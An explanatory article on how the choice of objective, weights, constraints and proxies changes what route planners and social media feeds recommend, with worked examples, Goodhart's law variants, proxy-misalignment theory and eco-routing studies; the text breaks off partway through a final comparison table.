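# How the choice of objective changes what route planners and social media feeds do

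## How the same predictions lead to different choices

Route planners and social media feeds are computer systems that choose among options for a person. A route planner such as Google Maps takes a starting point and a destination and recommends one of the many paths between them. A feed, such as the list of posts people see when they open Facebook or X, selects which recent posts a user sees and in what order. Feeds are one kind of recommender system, a technology also used by music services, news aggregators and online shops.

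Route planners and social media feeds both estimate the results of each option, such as how long a drive would take or how likely a user is to comment on a post, and then use those estimates to choose. Someone has to supply the criterion for choosing, called the objective, because the estimates alone don't determine whether a drive that takes 33 minutes and 2.5 litres of fuel is better than one that takes 30 minutes and 3.0 litres. If an engineer changes the objective but not the estimates, the system may choose a different route or put a different post at the top of the feed.

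The claim that a system's objective determines its impact on users and society starts from arithmetic that already sets some limits on the claim. Whether the claim is true is mostly a question for evidence.

### The steps from prediction to action

Route planners and feeds both start from a list of options. A route planner's options are alternative paths between the same two points. A feed has far more options, so it first has to shorten the list. Facebook (2021) put the number of available posts at more than 1,000 per user per day, and according to Meta's public description of the feed, *Facebook Feed AI system*, a lightweight model cuts the pool to about 500 before the main ranking begins. In the notes to its published code, X (2026), formerly Twitter, says it fills its "For You" feed with posts from accounts the user follows and posts that a similarity search finds elsewhere on the network.

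The next part of the system, the prediction model, estimates what would follow from each option. For a route, it estimates minutes and perhaps litres of fuel. For a post, it estimates the probability that a particular user will take each of several actions. X's notes list fifteen, from liking and replying to blocking the author and reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of the code that X released in August 2026, counts about sixty. Such recorded actions (clicks, likes, comments, reshares, time spent) are usually called engagement. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement more narrowly, as behaviour in the normal course of using a platform that people think correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else.

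A list of probabilities does not rank posts by itself, because one post may be more likely to get a like and another more likely to get a reply. The system therefore combines the predictions into a score for its objective, which is the quantity that designers set the system to maximise or minimise when it chooses. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* describes the general idea as a function that turns complex inputs into one number and a system that chooses the option with the largest number.

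In feeds the function is usually a weighted sum. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, reproduce a formula from leaked TikTok documents that adds up four terms: the chance of a like, the chance of a comment, the expected playing time and the chance that the user plays the video at all, each multiplied by its own weight. X publishes the same kind of formula:

Final score = Σ (weight × P(action))

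Here P(action) is the predicted probability of an action, and Σ means that the system adds up the products over all the actions. A weight is the number that sets how much one predicted outcome counts relative to another. Likes and reposts carry positive weights on X, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. (Engineers also use the word "weights" for the internal parameters of a prediction model. Those are a different thing, and training sets them automatically.)

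A system's predictions can be kept separate from its objective. In *ReAlign* (2026), a method for ordering recommendations, a separate component estimates an item's value for each of several goals, and people manually set the "business importance weight" that each estimate gets when the system serves its results. An operator can therefore change the objective without retraining the model.

A system may also have constraints, which are limits that an option must meet whatever its score. X drops posts from authors the user has blocked, however high the predicted chance of a like. A planner may rule out any route that takes more than a few minutes longer than the fastest. Constraints can apply before or after the scoring, and they are easy to confuse with adjustments to the score. For example, X multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the user does not follow the account. It also reduces the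 scores of further posts by the same author, to 62.5% for the second post and eventually to a floor of 25%. These discounts are part of the objective because a post that scores high enough can still be shown despite them.

Finally, a planner recommends one route, perhaps with others drawn in grey, while a feed shows many posts in order. In the August code, 50 posts come through the scoring and about 35 reach the screen. The extra posts are included because later safety checks remove some. Since a feed outputs a whole order instead of a single pick, a change of objective can affect it in more places, though a swap between the thirtieth and thirty-first posts may go unnoticed.

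At most companies, employees choose the weights. According to Milli and colleagues, they draw on A/B tests (trials that give two versions of a product to two random groups of users), surveys and judgement. Platforms often adjust the weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, which reports that Twitter had already changed its list once, soon after publishing it.

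A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer or the user cares about. Stray and colleagues think that most metrics in recommender systems are proxies. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, point out that a user may reply to a post out of anger or watch a video out of temptation, and they count an explicit like as better evidence of value than a click. The researcher Ziv Epstein, quoted in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), thinks platforms still rely on engagement because it is easy to measure. Minutes and litres are less troublesome, but they are proxies too, because a driver may also care about stress or about avoiding a left turn across a busy road.

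### Three routes

Suppose that a planner has found three routes across a city. All the figures are invented. Its prediction model estimates that route A takes 30 minutes and 3.0 litres of fuel, route B 33 minutes and 2.5 litres, and route C 29 minutes and 3.2 litres. The planner minimises

time + k × fuel

where k is a weight in minutes per litre. It expresses how many extra minutes of driving the planner will accept to save one litre.

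| Route | Minutes | Litres | Score at k = 2 | Score at k = 5.5 | Score at k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 3.0 | 36.0 | **46.5** | 54.0 |
| B | 33 | 2.5 | 38.0 | 46.75 | **53.0** |
| C | 29 | 3.2 | **35.4** | 46.6 | 54.6 |

The planner picks the route with the lowest score, and each of the three routes scores lowest somewhere in the table. Comparing the routes in pairs gives the exact values of k at which the choice changes. Route A takes one minute longer than C and uses 0.2 litres less, which is 5 extra minutes per litre saved. Route B takes three minutes longer than A and uses half a litre less, which is 6 extra minutes per litre saved. The planner therefore picks C when k is below 5, A when k is between 5 and 6, and B when k is above 6, with two routes tied at exactly 5 or 6.

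A designer could set k by dividing the price of a litre of fuel by the value of a minute to the driver. Suppose fuel costs €1.80 a litre. If a driver values an hour at €24, a minute is worth €0.40, so k is 4.5 and the planner recommends C. If a driver values an hour at €12, k is 9 and the planner recommends B. It recommends A only to drivers who value an hour at between €18 and €21.60. The predictions are the same for all these drivers, and the recommendations differ only because the drivers value their time differently.

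Suppose the planner minimises fuel, but only among routes that take at most 3 minutes longer than the fastest. The fastest route is C, at 29 minutes, so a route can take up to 32 minutes. This rules out B, which uses the least fuel but takes 33 minutes, and the planner picks A because it uses less fuel than C. If the designer raises the limit to 4 extra minutes, the planner picks B. If the designer lowers it to less than a minute, only C is left, and the planner recommends the route that uses the most fuel.

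So a constraint can matter as much as the objective. Knowing only that this planner minimises fuel is not enough to predict which of the three routes it would recommend. Google Maps applies a similar constraint in eco-routing (choosing routes by predicted fuel use, energy use or emissions). According to Google's help pages, it recommends the most efficient route when the arrival time is roughly the same as the fastest route's.

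Weights and limits also fail in different ways. A fourth route might take 60 minutes but use only 1.0 litre, perhaps because it is short and very slow. Under the weighted objective, it beats B once k passes 18, so a planner with k at 20 would send the driver on a 60-minute trip that could take 29 minutes. The 3-minute limit rules that route out however much fuel it saves, but it also rules out a route one minute over the limit, even when that extra minute would save a great deal of fuel.

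### Three posts

The feed example works the same way, except that the feed picks the post with the highest score. The figures are again invented. A user's feed has three candidate posts: a friend's holiday photo, a political dispute and a question about something local. The prediction model estimates the chance that the user will like each post and the chance that they will write a long comment on it. The table gives both predictions, the score when only likes count, and the scores when one long comment is worth 7, 9 or 30 likes.

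| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a long comment | Likes alone | Comment = 7 | Comment = 9 | Comment = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.002 | **0.20** | **0.214** | 0.218 | 0.26 |
| Political dispute | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.05 | 0.190 | **0.230** | **0.65** |
| Local question | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.10 | 0.184 | 0.208 | 0.46 |

Ranked by likes alone, the order is photo, question, dispute. With a long comment worth 30 likes, the dispute comes first and the photo last, an exact reversal. To find where the dispute overtakes the photo, set the two scores equal, with w as the weight on a long comment:

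0.20 + 0.002w = 0.05 + 0.02w

which gives w = 0.15 / 0.018, or about 8.3. The dispute passes the question earlier, at 6.25, and the question passes the photo at 10. Above 10 nothing further happens. A weight of 11 and a weight of 1,000 produce the same order.

Among 1,000 users like this one, the photo would collect about 200 likes and two long comments, and the dispute about 50 likes and 20 long comments. At a weight of 30, the comments supply 0.60 of the dispute's 0.65 points, so the dispute ranks first in all 1,000 feeds almost entirely because about 20 people are likely to write long comments. Most of the other 980 see it first without having any strong reaction that the formula could measure.

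The local question scores higher than the dispute on likes and higher than the photo on comments, but no positive weight w ranks it first. It would need w above 10 to pass the photo and below 6.25 to stay ahead of the dispute. A weighted sum can therefore pass over a good compromise at every weight. A constraint can avoid this. If the designer ranks by long comments but admits only posts with at least a 0.08 chance of a like, the dispute is excluded and the question ranks first.

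Real weights look stranger than these. X released its own on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian trade-press report, lists them: 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a link to the post, and −234 for reporting it. Some readers divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X's developers added a note to the code the next day to correct them. The weights multiply the predicted probability that one particular viewer will act, and have nothing to do with how many people already have. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so without a large weight it would hardly register. (Outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs, an objection that several readers raised in the comments on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.)

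Even a small chance of a rare action can change how the three invented posts rank. If we treat a long comment as a reply, apply X's weights for likes and replies, and ignore every other action and later adjustment, the dispute scores 0.125, and the photo and the question tie at 0.11. If the model also predicts a one in ten thousand chance that this user will report the dispute, and no chance that they will report the others, the dispute's score falls by 0.0234 to 0.1016, which moves it from first place to last.

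The objective can also treat posts differently. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X's code can add 15 to the reply weight for original posts between people who follow each other, raising it from 5 to 20. If the holiday photo came from such a friend, its score would rise from 0.11 to 0.14, enough to beat the dispute even without the report. The predicted chance that the user will reply to the photo would still be close to zero, as before.

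Over the years, Facebook has changed how much reactions and comments count in its formula. The documents on those changes provide real examples to compare with the invented one.

### When a new objective changes nothing

Changing the objective sometimes has no effect, most clearly when one option is best on every measure. If the planner choosing among A, B and C also found a route that took 28 minutes and used 2.4 litres, it would pick the new route at every value of k from zero up and under any delay limit. Drivers whose fastest route also uses the least fuel get the same recommendation whether or not they tick the box for fuel-efficient routes, as do drivers with only one sensible route. In a feed, if a user is more likely to like, comment on and share one post than any other, that post stays on top however the company weights the three actions.

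Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking, because every score grows or shrinks in proportion. A like worth 1 and a comment worth 30 give the same ranking as a like worth 0.5 and a comment worth 15. Because only the ratios between weights affect the ranking, Milli and colleagues fix the overall size of their set of weights at one. To interpret X's weight of 0.5 for a like, readers therefore need to know the other weights, and to interpret a headline that a platform has "doubled the weight on comments", they need to know whether the other weights changed too.

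The ratios between weights can also change considerably without changing any choice. In the routing example, k could rise from 1 to 4, making fuel four times as important, and every driver would still take route C. But a rise from 4.9 to 5.1 would move all of them to A. Choices change in jumps, at points that depend on which options are available and how close together they are, so it is hard to predict the effect of a new weight from its size. To measure it, somebody has to score real trips or posts with both the old and new weights and count how many choices differ.

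### Where the predictions do not stay the same

Both examples hold the predictions fixed. This is roughly accurate when an operator first changes a weight and becomes less accurate over time, though in some cases it is wrong from the start.

A new objective may require a prediction that the old one did not. A planner that minimises only time doesn't need fuel estimates, but one that also weighs fuel needs a model of fuel use. Google's model draws on the steepness of hills, stop-and-go traffic patterns, the type of road and the average consumption of vehicles in the region. Fuel use also depends on the engine. Diesel cars do relatively well on motorways, while hybrid and electric cars often do better in city traffic and on hills, where they recover energy in braking, so the most efficient route may depend on the type of car. If the driver doesn't name an engine type, Google Maps assumes petrol,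 so a hybrid owner who never changes the setting gets routes based on fuel predictions for a petrol car.

Feeds also need a new way to score posts for any goal beyond engagement. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) presents MySky, a feed with more than 60,000 daily users on the social network Bluesky. MySky scores each post on how likely the user is to like, share or comment on it and on how constructive it is, and gives the user a slider for each score. Moving a slider changes only the objective, so MySky is about as close to the worked example as a working product gets. But its makers first needed a way to score constructiveness, which they couldn't have got by reweighting likes and comments.

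Changing the objective can also change which options are considered, but it doesn't always. Meta's lightweight model selects roughly 500 posts before final scoring. If that model favours posts that did well under the old objective, a post that would score well under the new one may never be scored with the new weights.

Errors in a prediction matter more when the prediction has a larger weight. Suppose the model overestimates the chance of a long comment on the holiday photo by 0.01. If the feed ranks by likes alone, the error changes nothing. If long comments have a weight of 30, it adds 0.30 to the photo's score, which more than doubles the score and moves the photo above the question. Milli and colleagues prove a related result for a simplified market with one user and two content producers. When the producers do not adapt to the ranking, the best weight on an action for the user is higher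 if the action more reliably separates the better item from the worse one, and lower if predictions of the action are noisier. The right weight on comments therefore depends partly on how well the model predicts them, so the two parts of the system are less independent than the diagram suggests.

Over days and weeks, the objective also changes the predictions. X's model bases its predictions on each user's recent history of likes, replies and shares. If engineers raise the weight on replies, the feed shows more posts that people reply to. Users reply to some of them, those replies enter their histories, and the model's next estimates differ even if nobody has retrained it. When engineers do retrain it, they use records of behaviour under the new ranking. In the invented feed, the dispute's chance of a long comment might no longer be 0.02 after a month at the higher weight. It could rise if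 users got into the habit of arguing, or fall if they got tired of it.

The people who write the posts also respond to the weights. In the fuller version of their model, Milli and colleagues treat each prediction as the sum of the item's true value, the user's bias towards a given action, random noise and the producer's effort to provoke that action. They then work out how much effort each of the two producers makes when neither can gain by changing it. Other things being equal, effort on an action rises in proportion to the action's share of the weights and is lower for actions that are harder to manipulate. Both producers end up making the same effort, so neither gains in rank, even though both have spent effort and the predictions have risen for both. This result assumes that both find manipulation equally hard, which is presumably not true of a local newspaper and a professional provocateur.

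Drivers' choices affect the predictions more directly. One car switching from C to B doesn't change the travel times, but if a planner moves several thousand cars at once, B may no longer take 33 minutes, and the comparison the planner used to choose B may no longer hold.

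## Why maximising a proxy can miss what it stands for

A feed that could predict every comment perfectly, even after its ranking changed, could still serve its users badly. Comments are a proxy, and a post that draws many of them may be worth little to the people who read it. Researchers have worked out mathematically how maximising a proxy can miss what it stands for. Each result rests on assumptions, and under some of those assumptions maximising the proxy does no harm.

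### Choosing from the top of a noisy list

In a simple model of a feed, each post has a true value to the user, which nobody observes, and a proxy score, which the feed can calculate. Both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and their correlation is 0.5, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the feed shows the top 1% of posts by proxy score, those posts average about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean on the proxy, but only about 1.3 on true value.

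The first figure is the average of the top hundredth of any normal distribution. To get the second, multiply by the correlation: 0.5 × 2.67 = 1.33. The rest of the high score is luck. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy as true value plus random error, which gives

correlation = 1 / √(1 + ε²)

where ε² is the variance of the error divided by the variance of true value. A correlation of 0.5 means that ε² is 3, so three quarters of the variation in scores is error.

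| Posts shown | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 1.98 |

The true value of the posts a feed selects is always lower than their scores, and the gap grows as the feed selects a smaller share of top-scoring posts. But their true value also keeps rising, so a user is better off with the top 0.01% than with the top 1%, and much better off with either than with a random choice.

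This depends on the errors following a normal distribution, or bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also analyse errors that follow a power law, under which very large errors are rare but far more common than under a normal distribution. With these errors, and with true value spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average true value of the selected items rises at first as selection gets stricter, then eventually falls back to the average of all items. This is because only huge errors can produce the very highest scores, and a huge error can raise a poor post's score as easily as a good one's.

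For errors like these, they suggest a rough limit of √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation. Selecting a smaller fraction than this can be counterproductive. The limit is about half of all items at a correlation of 0.9, and 14% at 0.99. To select the top 1% safely, a feed would need a correlation of 0.99995, which no measure of human satisfaction is likely to reach.

Both calculations assume that the error is independent of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption. If value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error does, the average value of the selected items still rises without limit, even though the correlation within the selected group shrinks towards zero, an outcome they call benign. They also construct a case in which heavy-tailed errors tend to be largest where value is smallest, and stricter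 selection drives true value down to its minimum. A feed would resemble that case if the posts that provoked the most extreme reactions were mostly the least worthwhile.

A single correlation can also hide differences between users. More clicks might mean more satisfaction for most people but less for a minority who fall for clickbait, and the overall correlation could still look good. *PROXIMA* (2026), a method for judging the proxies that companies use in A/B tests, therefore checks for which groups of users a proxy gives the wrong signal.

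### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording is better known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people lump together under this name.

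The selection calculation is an example of the first, which they call regressional, because anyone who selects on an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. This affects route planners too. Suppose ten routes all take 30 minutes, and the planner's estimates are typically off by 2 minutes in either direction. The planner recommends the route with the lowest estimate, which will on average be about 27 minutes. The driver therefore arrives about three minutes later than predicted, on average, although no other route would have been faster. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) connects this effect with the "optimizer's curse", the tendency of the option that looks best to turn out worse than expected.

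*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it by pulling each estimate towards the typical value. If all the estimates are equally reliable and start from the same typical value, the correction makes the predicted arrival time more accurate but doesn't change the order of the routes. It can change the order when some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, a back street that few cars have driven down might lose its apparent two-minute lead.

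In the extremal form, the proxy tracks the goal in the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the gauge's limit. In a feed, a post with ten comments may well be more interesting than one with none, but a post with 2,000 comments may be a heated argument. A fuel model fitted to ordinary roads could fail in the same way on a steep mountain track. A planner that minimises fuel is more likely to recommend the track if the model underestimates the fuel needed to drive it.

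The causal form arises when the person using the measure changes what produces it. If a company opens the reply box automatically under each post, replies may go up without the posts getting any better. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a planner who picks windy sites for windmills and then builds so many that they slow the wind. A navigation app can similarly slow traffic on a quiet road by sending thousands of drivers down it.

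In the adversarial form, other people exploit the proxy for goals of their own. During a campaign against rats in colonial Hanoi, the authorities paid a bounty for each tail, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Writers exploit a social media feed in a similar way when they provoke arguments to get comments, and a resident exploits a route planner by reporting a false road closure to keep traffic off their street. Most theory on proxies is about a system that changes its own behaviour to score better. *CHASE* (2026) instead holds the ranking system fixed and studies outside producers who rewrite their content to suit it, which changes the pool of content the system ranks.

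These mechanisms call for different responses. Better statistics can correct an over-optimistic travel time, but they won't stop people from writing bait.

### When the proxy leaves something out

The noise in the selection calculation has no consistent direction. Leaving diversity out of a feed's objective is a different kind of mistake, because reducing diversity may then improve the system's score. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study when such an omission is harmful.

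In one model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and would like more of each, but a system maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. The attributes share a limited resource, such as the user's attention or the space on a screen, so they cannot all rise together. The system can keep raising the attributes in its proxy only by taking resources from the others.

Their example is a feed whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The proxy includes revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure. The following figures are invented to show one path through that model, and they assume that no attribute can fall below zero.

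| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | **14.14** | 14.14 |

At first the proxy and true utility rise together, but true utility peaks halfway through. After that, the proxy keeps improving while the feed gets worse. In the last step, the system gives up two points of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 points on the proxy. A company that watched only the proxy would see continued progress with diminishing returns.

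Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the system settles into a stable state, it pushes every attribute the proxy omits to its minimum. That minimum may be tolerable, but their main theorem gives conditions for unbounded loss. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Then, for any outcome, however bad, a low enough minimum for that attribute guarantees that the system will eventually do at least as badly, whichever incomplete proxy the designer picked.

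Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition would hold. An attribute's sensitivity is the utility gained per unit of the shared resource spent on it. It is enough that each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the attribute grows, that utility and resource use both add up across attributes, and that every attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the resource. Without diminishing returns, the result can fail. If a point of diversity always used as much of the resource as a point of revenue and added as much utility, the system could swap one for the other forever and leave total utility unchanged.

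The floor also limits how literally "unbounded" can be taken. A feed can't cover fewer than one topic, and a route can't be more unpleasant than the worst road in the area. With floors like these, the theorem supports only the weaker result that omitted attributes fall to their lowest possible level, and how much that matters depends on how low that level is.

The paper also proves that several remedies can work. One is to require the system to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain on a suitably defined proxy is a real gain. This is a stronger form of the constraint in the three-route example. But in the table above it would have blocked even the first, beneficial changes, because the feed starts at its resource limit and can increase revenue only by reducing diversity or well-being. It also requires the system to protect things that the designer was unable to list.

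Another remedy is to keep updating the proxy so that it always contains the attributes with the highest current sensitivity. If the system wastes no resources and moves slowly enough between updates, true utility keeps rising until the most sensitive attributes become equally sensitive. In the example, revenue and engagement quality are the right proxy at the start, where they are seven times as sensitive as the other two attributes. At the midpoint all four are equally sensitive, and the designer should stop. The two remedies can be combined by letting the system trade only the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one while the rest stay frozen, which leads to the best possible state.

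The designer can do this without a complete formula for utility, but needs to know which attributes currently matter most, and so has to check well-being as well as revenue. Speed matters too, because a system that gets from the first row to the last between two reviews will have caused the harm before anyone can correct it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists this paper among several works on limiting how hard a system optimises when its objective is wrong.

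An objective that leaves nothing out can also fail if it puts a small value on the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which a system earns a large reward for reaching a final goal, then must wait a long time before it can try again. An intermediate step is worth nothing in itself, but the proxy gives it a twentieth of the final reward. The system then scores highest on the proxy by staying at the intermediate step permanently, because a small reward at every moment adds up to more than a large one that comes rarely.

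### Users who stay longer and get less

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that is meant only to make its users happy but fails because it infers what they want from what they do. The paper compares the platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips because it is empty. The guest who emptied it may have loved the chips, or may have hoped somebody would take the bowl away.

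In the model, a user views one item after another. Each item is worth v on average while the user is interested, and the time it takes is worth W, the value of doing something else. After each item there is a probability q that the user still wants more. Once interest runs out, further items are worth nothing and still cost W. The user would like to leave at that point, but each item also has a probability p of setting off an impulse to view the next one before the user has thought about it. The authors call p "moreishness". The averages for a visit are:

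Items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers the ones viewed on impulse. The user knows both averages in advance and doesn't open the feed if the net benefit would be negative.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.75, so that the user wants four items and gains 2 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to the user |
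|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.875 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 (the user stays away) |

As the feed gets more moreish, the user views almost three times as many items but gets an eighth as much benefit. The user quits altogether somewhere between p = 0.875 and p = 0.9. When only moreishness varies, engagement provably peaks exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero. A company that raised p a little at a time would see engagement rise in every test until its users suddenly left.

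The company could also have lengthened the visit by finding better posts. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.75 to 0.875, the user views an average of eight items instead of four, the same as at a moreishness of 0.8. But the benefit doubles from 8 to 16, whereas at that moreishness it had halved.

More detailed records of session length would not show how much a feed benefits its users. Users view five items on average both in a feed where q is 0.75 and p is 0.5 and in one where q is 0.5 and p is 0.75. Session length is the number of wanted items plus the number of unwanted ones, so swapping the two probabilities leaves its whole distribution unchanged. Yet the benefit is 7 in the first feed and 1 in the second. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues more generally that the gap between engagement and welfare is not a prediction error, so more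 behavioural data will not close it, and better prediction under the same objective may widen it.

Other data can help. A company could ask users after a session whether they were glad of the time they spent, or count how many people choose to open the app at all. It could also suggest a break during a session. People who are still interested will mostly carry on, while those who were scrolling on impulse get a chance to leave. A large drop in viewing after breaks is therefore a sign of moreish content.

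Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement gives users nearly the best result possible if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. When more moreish posts are also more enjoyable, users may do best with a moderate level of moreishness. Apart from moreishness, maximising engagement can diverge from what is best for users in this model only when some content holds people's interest for longer but is worth less per item, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

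The users in this model have the unusual ability to know, before opening the feed, how long they will get stuck. Real users who underestimate this might keep visiting at a moreishness of 0.9 and end up worse off, and the company would not see them quit. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) similarly separates the enrichment an item offers from its pull on the user. Neither model fits route planning very well. Few drivers stay on a slow road out of temptation, and a planner can compare its predicted travel time with the actual one, whereas a feed has no measurement of a post's true value.

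*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the same model to users who try to train the feed by deliberately skipping tempting items. Suppose a tempting video holds a user for ten minutes and a worthwhile one for four. An algorithm that maximises viewing time will recommend the worthwhile video over the tempting one only if the user opens the tempting one less than 40% of the time. Each time the user skips the tempting video, they give up a little enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

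Shirali proves that users can steer the algorithm if they look further ahead than a critical horizon, while the rest end up serving its objective. The horizon can be long, partly because other users really prefer the tempting videos and the algorithm has to distinguish between the two groups. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that means "not interested", shortens it considerably. This assumes that the algorithm already accounts for the users' strategies and responds in the way that best serves its objective, so it is still unclear how many clicks a real feed would need.

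### When a crude proxy is better than none

An imperfect objective may still be better than the alternative. In the selection example, random choice scored 0 and the crude proxy scored 1.33. In the four-attribute feed, the combined welfare of users and company stayed at or above its starting level until the last small step. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes this kind of comparison in its definition of reward hacking, which is when a system scores well on a proxy at the expense of the real goal. Under that definition, a proxy has failed if optimising it gives a worse true result than a baseline policy, such as typical human driving.

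When values and errors are normally distributed, selecting by a proxy beats choosing at random if the proxy has any positive correlation with the true goal. In other cases, whether it does depends on how extreme the errors are, how strictly the system selects and whether its choices change the people or places it measures. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 versions of a simple recommender and chose the one that scored best on a proxy. The proxy correlated 0.8 with true satisfaction, but it underestimated how far past recommendations would shift the user's stated tastes. The chosen version had a true score of 986, while the best had 56,539. They call the example suggestive, which seems right because the model represents content as a single number.

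Feeds also lack a neutral baseline, because even showing the newest posts first is a ranking rule, and it favours people who post often. Stray and colleagues ask what social media should optimise for if not engagement, and point out that a rule against bad content doesn't settle which of the remaining posts to show.

A designer can also improve the proxy by combining several, as Milli and colleagues do when they infer value from many kinds of behaviour. If four proxies each correlate 0.5 with true value and their errors are independent, their average correlates about 0.76 with it. The top 1% by that average would then have a mean true value of 2.0 instead of 1.33. But if anger drives comments, shares and viewing time, their errors are not independent, and averaging these proxies helps much less.

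These theorems show that a proxy can fail badly and under what conditions it will, but they cannot show how often real systems meet those conditions. Researchers would have to measure how moreish Facebook is, or whether the errors in a comment count have heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi call for measurements of such tails in real applications, but measuring a proxy's error requires separate evidence of what people value, which for feeds is much scarcer than clicks.

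## Recorded trips and posts scored under other objectives

Researchers can find out how much an objective matters, without changing anyone's route or feed, by taking recorded trips or posts that people saw and working out what a different objective would have chosen. They keep the options and predictions fixed and change only the objective, as in the examples of three routes and three posts, but with thousands of real cases.

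### How often the fastest route is also the greenest

Huang and Peng (2018), in *Eco-Routing based on a Data Driven Fuel Consumption Model*, used six months of driving records from more than 2,000 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They fed the recorded speeds and gradients into a simulator that calculates how much petrol a mid-sized car would burn, then fitted a prediction model to the results. On stretches of road held back for testing, the model's average error was 10%, compared with 38% for an older kind of model based on average speed.

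They then took 3,031 pairs of places that people often drove between in the weekday evening rush, and searched the whole road network for the best route under four objectives. The fastest routes took 9 minutes 14 seconds on average and used 0.53 kg of petrol. The routes that used the least fuel took 47 seconds longer than the fastest routes and used 13.9% less petrol. The shortest routes took 57 seconds longer than the fastest and used only 9.5% less petrol.

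The fourth objective was to minimize fuel with a limit on extra time. To apply the limit, Huang and Peng's planner adds predicted fuel and predicted time, giving time much more weight as a route approaches the limit. No route it chose took more than 6.5% longer than the fastest route. On average, its routes took five seconds longer and used 5.2% less fuel.

The least-fuel route differed from the fastest route for 72% of the pairs, and for 45% with the time limit.

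In *Navigation Application Programming Interface Route Fuel Saving Opportunity Assessment*, Zhu, Holden and Gonder (2018) of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory examined how often drivers could have taken a greener route. They collected 44,805 trips that Californians had driven between 2010 and 2012 and requested alternatives from Google's route service, which usually returned two or three per trip. For a conventional car, a greener route existed on 31% of the trips. Taking it would have saved 12.2% of the fuel used on those trips, or 4.5% of the fuel used on all trips.

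The earlier work they review includes a study of Lund, in Sweden. Ericsson, Larsson and Brundell-Freij (2006), in *Optimizing route choice for lowest fuel consumption*, estimated typical fuel use on the city's streets from about 15,000 recorded journeys, then looked for routes that would use less fuel for 109 real trips. They found one for 46% of the trips, with an average saving of 8.2% on those trips. That is roughly 4% over all 109 trips, close to the Californian figure.

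Zhu and colleagues also ran their 44,805 trips through a fuel model for hybrid cars, with the same alternatives and objective as before. The new predictions changed the choice of route. With them, 39% of the trips had a greener alternative, and the saving on those trips rose to 17.8%.

*A Holistic Approach for Equity-aware Carbon Reduction of Ridesharing Platforms* (Sahebdel, Zeynali and colleagues, 2024) compared Google's shortest, fastest and most fuel-efficient routes for 44,794 trips taken through RideAustin, a non-profit ride-hailing service in Texas. Choosing the most fuel-efficient route instead of the fastest reduced emissions by 4.2% and made trips take 3% longer, or 36 seconds on a 20-minute ride.

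| Study | Greenest route compared with | Trips where they differ | Fuel or emissions saved, all trips | Average change in trip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and Peng, no time limit | Fastest route | 72% | 13.9% | +47 seconds |
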